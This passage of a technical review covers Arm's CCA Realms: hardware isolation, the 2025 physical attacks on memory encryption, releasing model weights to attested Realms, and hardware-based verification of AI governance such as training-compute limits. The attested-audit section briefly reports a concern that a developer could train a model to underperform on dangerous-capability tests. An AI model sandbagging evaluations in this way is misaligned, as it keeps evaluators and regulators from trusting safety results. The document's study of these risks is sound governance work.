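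How the TMM separates the virtual machines depends on the age of the chip. If the Secure world has its own hypervisor level, which has been an option since Armv8.4, the TMM runs there and gives each virtual machine its own stage 2 tables. On earlier chips, the TMM runs at EL3 and write-protects each guest's page tables so that the guest cannot map another's memory. The guest operating system also needs changes, because the TMM has to emulate much of the virtualisation in software.

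Xu and colleagues tested both versions on real Arm servers with programs such as Redis, MongoDB and Nginx. The version for newer chips added less than 29.7% overhead on I/O-heavy workloads. The version for older chips outperformed ordinary virtual machines on most workloads, probably because its guests avoided the usual overhead of virtualising the processor and memory.

Correct responses to CCA-style calls therefore don't show that the chip has RME. virtCCA has no Granule Protection Table, and TrustZone does not require memory encryption. A remote owner can distinguish virtCCA from CCA only by tracing the platform token's signature to a manufacturer that confirms the chip has RME. A verifier that checked the token's format but accepted any signing key could accept an imitation as CCA.

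### Physical attacks on memory encryption

In late 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on Intel and AMD machines. Each used inexpensive hardware on the connection between the processor and its memory. The attacks require physical access to the server, which a cloud operator has.

| Attack | Type of memory | Reported equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Read and altered SGX-protected memory, and defeated SEV-SNP's attestation |
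| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD machines, and forged TDX evidence |

The stolen attestation keys are the most serious result. Reading one virtual machine's memory exposes that machine's secrets, but an attacker with a working attestation key can make an unprotected computer look genuine and collect the secrets that owners send to it. TDX shares this risk with SGX because Intel's enclaves sign the attestation evidence for both. TEE.fail showed that the problem can extend to accelerators, since attestation for Nvidia's GPUs also relies on a trustworthy virtual machine beside them.

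Intel and AMD replied that this kind of physical attack is outside their threat models. Customers could easily have expected more protection from TDX, since Cheng and colleagues included attackers who probe the memory bus in their 2023 account of its threat model, although they noted that TDX had no defence against someone restoring old memory contents. Because the vendors exclude these attacks, an owner who uses TDX or SEV-SNP must also rely on the data centre to keep attackers away from the servers.

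CCA does not clearly offer stronger memory protection than TDX or SEV-SNP. Arm requires chips to encrypt Realm memory but leaves integrity checks and replay protection to the chipmaker. TDX and SEV-SNP already encrypt each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, and the 2025 attacks still succeeded against both, so per-Realm keys alone would not stop similar attacks on CCA. Even if a chip's attestation token listed protection against both tampering and replay, the owner would be relying on the chipmaker's description until someone tested the chip.

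Researchers did not test CCA in the three 2025 attacks, which they published before Microsoft announced its first production Cobalt 200 servers that November. Equipment made for DDR4 or DDR5 modules would not fit Vera, which uses a different type of removable module, but the different connector would not fix any weakness in its encryption. If few attacks on CCA chips appear in their first years, the most likely reason is that few researchers have had the hardware.

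### CCA in chips, Linux and the cloud

By December 2026, customers could rent machines with CCA-capable processors from several large cloud companies. Renting a Realm would also require working firmware, a hypervisor that can manage Realms, and a provider that offers Realms as a service.

Nvidia's Vera processor has CCA, unlike its predecessor Grace. According to Nvidia, the Vera Rubin platform is in full production, and each NVL72 rack combines 36 Vera processors with 72 Rubin accelerators. A Realm on Vera would run the processor's part of an AI workload and check whether the attached accelerators can be trusted. The accelerators connect to Vera through NVLink-C2C, which lets the chips share a coherent view of memory, so coherent device assignment is important here. Systems with Rubin accelerators do not always have CCA, because Nvidia also allows x86 host processors in the smaller HGX Rubin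 NVL8.

Vera reached cloud customers in late 2026:

- Oracle made servers with standalone Vera processors generally available in October, as Roach (2026), in *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment*, reported.
- Microsoft had NVL72 racks running in its data centres by 19 November, according to Salvator (2026), in *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs*.
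- Amazon's Vera Rubin machines became generally available on 1 December, as Buck (2026), in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, announced for Nvidia.

Cobalt 200 is a general-purpose processor with 132 cores. According to Kishan (2026), in *Ignite 2026*, its virtual machines were generally available in 14 Azure regions by late November 2026, with a target of 23 by year-end. When Microsoft opened the earlier preview, it advertised default memory encryption but did not mention CCA or confidential virtual machines. Default encryption alone does not stop the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's memory.

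Linux support was also incomplete. Linux can run as a guest inside a Realm, but a cloud server also needs a host that can create and manage Realms, which Price's patches are meant to support. Nvidia's *Platform Software Patches and Configurations Addendum* lists more than 40 CCA patches for Vera as not yet in mainline Linux, and Nvidia carries them in its own version of the 6.18 kernel. An earlier patch set for Ubuntu was based on the tenth version of Price's series and added support for Memory Encryption Contexts.

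One patch in Nvidia's list is titled "Prevent Device mappings for Realms", which suggests that the listed software could not yet assign a Rubin accelerator to a Realm, even though Vera's hardware supports it. Nvidia may have other software that can.

Nvidia's first steps with cloud providers on Vera Rubin take a different approach. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes using its confidential computing with virtual machines, containers or whole "bare-metal" servers. Microsoft introduced a technology preview of the bare-metal form in November, according to its *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026). In this form, the customer controls the operating system that runs directly on the server, which is part of the trusted computing base. A Realm's owner, by contrast, does not need to trust the host operating system.

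Like a CCA token, the preview's evidence binds a platform token for the firmware to a second token for the customer's software. The second token contains measurements of the host's kernel, whereas a Realm token contains measurements of a virtual machine. Microsoft designed its demonstration for one server with four Rubin accelerators, each supplying its own measurements. A local verifier checks the evidence, which traces back to an Nvidia root certificate, before the server loads a 397-billion-parameter model. This protects a model on Vera hardware from the infrastructure operator, but it does not let customers rent Realms.

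Intel and AMD are ahead of Arm in services customers can use. Microsoft already sells TDX virtual machines and, in November 2026, made TDX protection generally available for some container workloads. For confidential containers with Nvidia accelerators, Nvidia's *supported platforms* lists Intel processors with TDX and AMD processors with SEV-SNP, but none from Arm. A customer who wanted to rent a confidential virtual machine with an accelerator in December 2026 would therefore probably have used an Intel or AMD host.

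## What Realms can do for model weights and AI governance

A company could use attested hardware to keep its model's weights secret, to prove which computation it ran, or to prove that it ran nothing else. CCA's isolation helps directly with secrecy, and its attestation can show which software a Realm started with. CCA has no mechanism for showing that a company ran nothing else, although some proposals for governing AI need such proof.

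### Releasing weights to a Realm

Suppose a developer wants to serve a model from a cloud provider's machines without trusting the provider with the weights. The developer encrypts the weights, stores the encrypted file with the provider and keeps the decryption key in its own key service. The provider starts a Realm with the developer's serving software, which contains no secrets. The Realm accepts an accelerator, then sends the key service its attestation token and the accelerator's signed evidence. Before releasing the key, the service checks that:

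- the token passes the same checks as in the earlier disk-key example, from the chipmaker's signature to the Realm's public key, and reports adequate memory protection
- the Realm Initial Measurement matches an approved build of the serving software, and the extensible measurements match approved settings
- the accelerator is genuine and runs approved firmware, and the serving software will accept no other kind
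- the machine is on the developer's list, and the developer has not already released as many copies as it intended

The host can start any number of identical Realms, and each can obtain a valid token, so the key service has to limit the number of copies.

| Attempted theft | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A host administrator copies the stored file | Fails | The administrator has no key |
| A host administrator reads the Realm's memory through the hypervisor | Fails | The Granule Protection Check blocks the access |
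| A host administrator changes the serving software so that it leaks the weights | Fails | The measurement changes, so the service withholds the key |
| An outsider exploits a bug in the approved software | Can succeed | The attacker acts from inside the Realm |
| An attacker steals a platform's attestation key | Can succeed | The attacker can forge a token on an unprotected computer |
| An attacker steals a firmware signing key | Can succeed | A service that accepts any firmware from that signer will accept malicious firmware |
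| A customer trains an imitation on the model's answers | Can succeed | The attacker only needs normal access |
| The operator attacks the memory chips physically | Depends on the chip | CCA does not require integrity or replay protection |

The developer's own systems also remain a target. If an attacker alters the serving software before the developer approves it, the altered build will pass every check. A white paper on confidential inference by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) therefore covers the software build environment and the procedure for supplying the model, as well as the inference service.

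Advice to protect weights with confidential computing predates CCA servers. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) recommended it, according to SecurityWeek. The report's framework has five security levels and, by the count in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, 38 distinct types of attack. Its 2026 successor for the top level, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, aims to stop priority operations by the world's most capable states. A Realm could be only one component of such a defence, since cheap physical attacks have defeated similar hardware. Protecting weights also doesn't protect the algorithmic insights behind them, which a later RAND report warns can leak through conversations and visible screens.

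### Experiments with models in Realms

In *GuaranTEE*, Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues (2024) used a simulator to run a 16 MB image-recognition model in a Realm and in an ordinary virtual machine. Their design was for phones and other personal devices whose owners the model's provider does not trust. Each inference took 361.6 million instructions in the Realm, about 1.6 times the 222.2 million it took in the ordinary machine. Starting the Realm took about 27 times as many instructions as starting the ordinary machine with a 98 MB initial image, and about 37 times as many with a 139 MB image. Keeping weights out of the initial image therefore reduces startup work, which is a reason besides secrecy to load them after launch. The team also designed an attestation step but could not run it, because the simulator lacked the component that signs platform tokens.

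*An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, tested eight models, the largest a chat assistant with 1.1 billion parameters. Inference in a Realm took 17% to 22% more instructions. Passing inputs and outputs between the Realm and the host sometimes doubled the instruction count for that stage, but the stage made up little of the total. The overhead for the image model from GuaranTEE fell to 21%, but the two studies used different firmware and counted instructions differently, so the drop may not reflect a real improvement.

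Both studies used Arm's simulator, which counts instructions accurately but does not model caches or timing. Bertschi and Shinde (2025) argue in *OpenCCA* that instruction counts are a poor substitute for performance measurements. Their software runs the CCA firmware on a $250 development board with an older Arm processor and imitates the missing hardware features, but it provides none of CCA's security.

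Measurements on OpenCCA suggest that the simulator studies could understate the overhead of a Realm. A round trip between the host and the RMM took 932 instructions but 3,370 processor cycles, or about 3.6 cycles per instruction. Booting a confidential virtual machine with 1 GB of memory took about 1.4 cycles per instruction. Realms add many such round trips, so a workload that runs 20% more instructions in a Realm could take more than 20% longer. OpenCCA may exaggerate the difference, because it clears stored address translations at every switch to make up for the missing CCA hardware.

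| Experiment | Platform | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GuaranTEE | Arm simulator | 62% more instructions per inference |
| On-device protection study | Arm simulator | 17% to 22% more instructions per inference |
| OpenCCA | Armv8.2 development board | 3,370 cycles for a round trip to the RMM |

None of these experiments used CCA silicon, and the two that ran models used no accelerator. They show that the software works with small models, but they are a poor basis for estimating the overhead of serving a large model from a Realm on Vera.

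Abdollahi and colleagues also tested how much a model's answers reveal about its training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in that data. Hiding the weights in a Realm cut the attacker's success rate by 8.3 percentage points on average, but the attack often still worked. Against one image model, an attacker with a large set of similar data was right 91.9% of the time with access to the weights and 85.8% of the time without it.

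### Proving which computation ran

In an attested audit, a Realm could support a developer's claim that its model passed a safety test. The developer keeps the weights secret, and the evaluator keeps the questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them. Both parties inspect the audit software and agree on its measurement, and each checks the Realm's token before sending its encrypted material. The software extends the Realm's measurements with hashes of the weights and the test, runs the test, and releases only the score, signed with a key that the token covers.

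If the Realm that serves customers later reports the same hash of the weights as in the audit, a verifier can also conclude that the developer deployed the audited model. CCA's tokens can hold all of this evidence. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) recommend such private evaluations as an early use of existing confidential computing hardware.

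A genuine score can still be misleading. Petrie and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, and they call preventing this a very difficult open problem. The Realm also cannot verify that data from outside is authentic. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on identifying AI agents, argues that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough for governance without evidence of what the agent can do.

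Customers of the large AI companies cannot yet get even basic evidence of which model produced an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors' interfaces and found none that attested this. It judged that vendors could adapt existing infrastructure to meet a legal requirement for such attestation within two to three years.

### Governance proposals and the hardware they assume

Early proposals focused on controlling AI chips after sale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a RAND scheme for "offline licensing", in which a chip whose licence expired would drop to 1% of its performance. A second RAND scheme would allow fast connections only within an approved group of chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, also promoted governable chips. In December 2024, it proposed encouraging chipmakers by exempting chips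 with specified security and governance features from new export restrictions (CNAS, 2024). Ansari cites an estimate that such chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses location checks and offline licensing. The same year, Petrie and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which would place each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors all data and instructions passing in and out. This processor could sign claims about the chip's work or, optionally, block work that broke agreed rules. A Realm can do neither for a whole chip, because the RMM isolates virtual machines and does not check what they compute.

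Petrie and colleagues refer to confidential computing in general, and *Beyond Training* discusses Google's and Nvidia's products. Other works from 2026 name CCA but disagree about its importance. *Who Governs the Machine?* lists it with TDX and SEV-SNP among the most mature attestation technologies for AI agents. That overstates CCA's readiness, because cloud customers still could not readily rent Realms in December 2026. Ansari calls CCA an "edge case" that might help monitor AI on personal devices but is not a near-term basis for large-scale training.

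Ansari's view needs updating for Vera, because he argued partly that confidential computing could not yet span several accelerators, and NVIDIA now describes protection across a full rack of 72. His doubts about training are still reasonable, since the largest runs use far more accelerators than one rack holds. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, suggest a more limited role for CCA, as the processor's root of trust beside an accelerator that protects its own memory. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise concludes that current hardware can protect weights, but that most confidential computing is still limited to the main processor.

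### Could Realms verify a limit on training?

Imagine an agreement that limits training runs to 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A state offers Realm tokens as evidence that its companies comply. The tokens would be sufficient only if all of these premises held:

1. The evidence is reliable even if the machines' owner wants to falsify it.
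2. The measurements reveal the size and kind of training.
3. Every relevant machine produces evidence.
4. All parties accept whoever controls the signing keys and the list of approved software.
5. Overseers can still detect misuse that a Realm hides from its operator.

**Reliable evidence.** A cloud provider usually has commercial reasons to protect its customers, but under this agreement the owner of the machines may be the one cheating, with unlimited physical access and a strong motive to extract an attestation key. FlexHEG uses an enclosure that erases the signing key when it detects tampering and can also disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues expect that reaching a very high standard of physical security will take several years, and suggest that early systems could rely on locks, seals and cameras.

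Ansari argues that governance hardware only needs to reveal tampering, much as nuclear inspections do, not make it impossible. This is a reasonable standard for declared data centres that inspectors can visit. Seals and cameras might reveal the equipment needed for the 2025 memory attacks. CCA does not specify a sealed, monitored enclosure, so the parties would have to add one.

A launch measurement identifies the training program but not how long it will run or what the model is for. Suppose a company trains a model in three Realms, one after another, and each performs 4 × 10^24 operations before passing the partly trained weights to the next. Each Realm could stay below a compute limit even though the model's total, 1.2 × 10^25 operations, exceeds it. An approved program could prevent this by signing a running total with each saved copy of the weights and refusing to load weights without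 a signed total. The parties would then rely on the program's accounting, which they could inspect in advance.

The purpose of a computation is harder to verify. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches for security flaws. The computation may be the same whether the user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them, so no measurement of the hardware or software can distinguish the two purposes.

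Realm tokens are weakest at showing that all compute has been accounted for, because they only describe work that someone chose to run in a Realm. The host can run an ordinary virtual machine with different accelerators on the same server without changing the Realm's token. A server that never runs a Realm produces no token, so a missing token could mean that the machine was idle, switched off or training a secret model.

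To show that nothing else ran, a verifier needs to account for all the available computing capacity. Suppose a declared site has 72 accelerators, which could supply 2,160 accelerator-days in a 30-day month. If Realms account for 1,500 of these, the verifier still has 660 to explain. That requires a trustworthy counter on every accelerator, including those outside Realms, and CCA does not provide one. FlexHEG could, because its guarantee processor monitors everything the chip does. According to the FlexHEG proposal, such devices could also show that no model trained on a given set of chips had exceeded a limit.

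Even perfect counters would miss chips that nobody had declared. Proposals for finding them include chip registries, monitoring of chip factories, power measurements and inspections. Ansari says inspections and basic power monitoring could be deployed now, but on-chip metering still needs research. He notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. Realm tokens could add evidence of what declared machines were doing, but proof that every chip had been declared would have to come from elsewhere.

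Someone must decide which chipmakers to trust, which software to approve and when to revoke a key. States might fear that a rival government could force its chipmaker to endorse false evidence. Petrie and colleagues propose open designs, destructive inspection of sample chips, and rule changes that need signatures from several states. These measures would spread control, but negotiating them could be as hard as building the hardware.

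CCA has one political advantage over licensing schemes. A verifier can reject a token but cannot use it to switch off another country's chips. Ansari warns that many states would refuse to give anyone that power.

**Detecting misuse.** A Realm that hides a company's weights from a cloud provider can also hide a criminal's work. An attacker who takes over the operating system inside a Realm can conceal programs from the owner's monitoring tools, and the host cannot look inside to find them.

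*RealmEye* proposes putting an inspector in the RMM, which can already read a Realm's memory and registers. The inspector reads the operating system's list of running programs directly and checks its table of system functions for tampering. The RMM encrypts the results for the Realm's owner before passing them through the host. The RMM can also control when scans run, so that a malicious host cannot warn an intruder. On Arm's simulator, RealmEye found a program hidden by Diamorphine, which is real malware, and identified how it was hidden. The prototype used a fixed encryption key, which a production version would replace with one tied to attestation.

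RealmEye solves the Realm owner's problem, but the operator still cannot see inside the Realm. A regulator could require a version that also reports agreed findings to an outside body. The modified RMM would have a different measurement, so developers could detect the change before releasing their weights. The modification would also add code to the trusted computing base of every Realm on the machine.

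RealmEye's designers ruled out an inspector inside the Realm because they believed CCA had no privilege levels there. Planes provide such levels on systems that support them, so an owner could run an inspector in Plane 0 without changing the RMM.

Neither design would detect a harmful request to a model otherwise working normally. To address this, the developer could build misuse filters into the serving software, and the key service could release the weights only to builds that include them. The filters would not constrain a customer who brought their own model. The operator could then monitor that customer only through outside signs, such as billing records, power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that classifiers using such signals have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested them against users who disguise their work.
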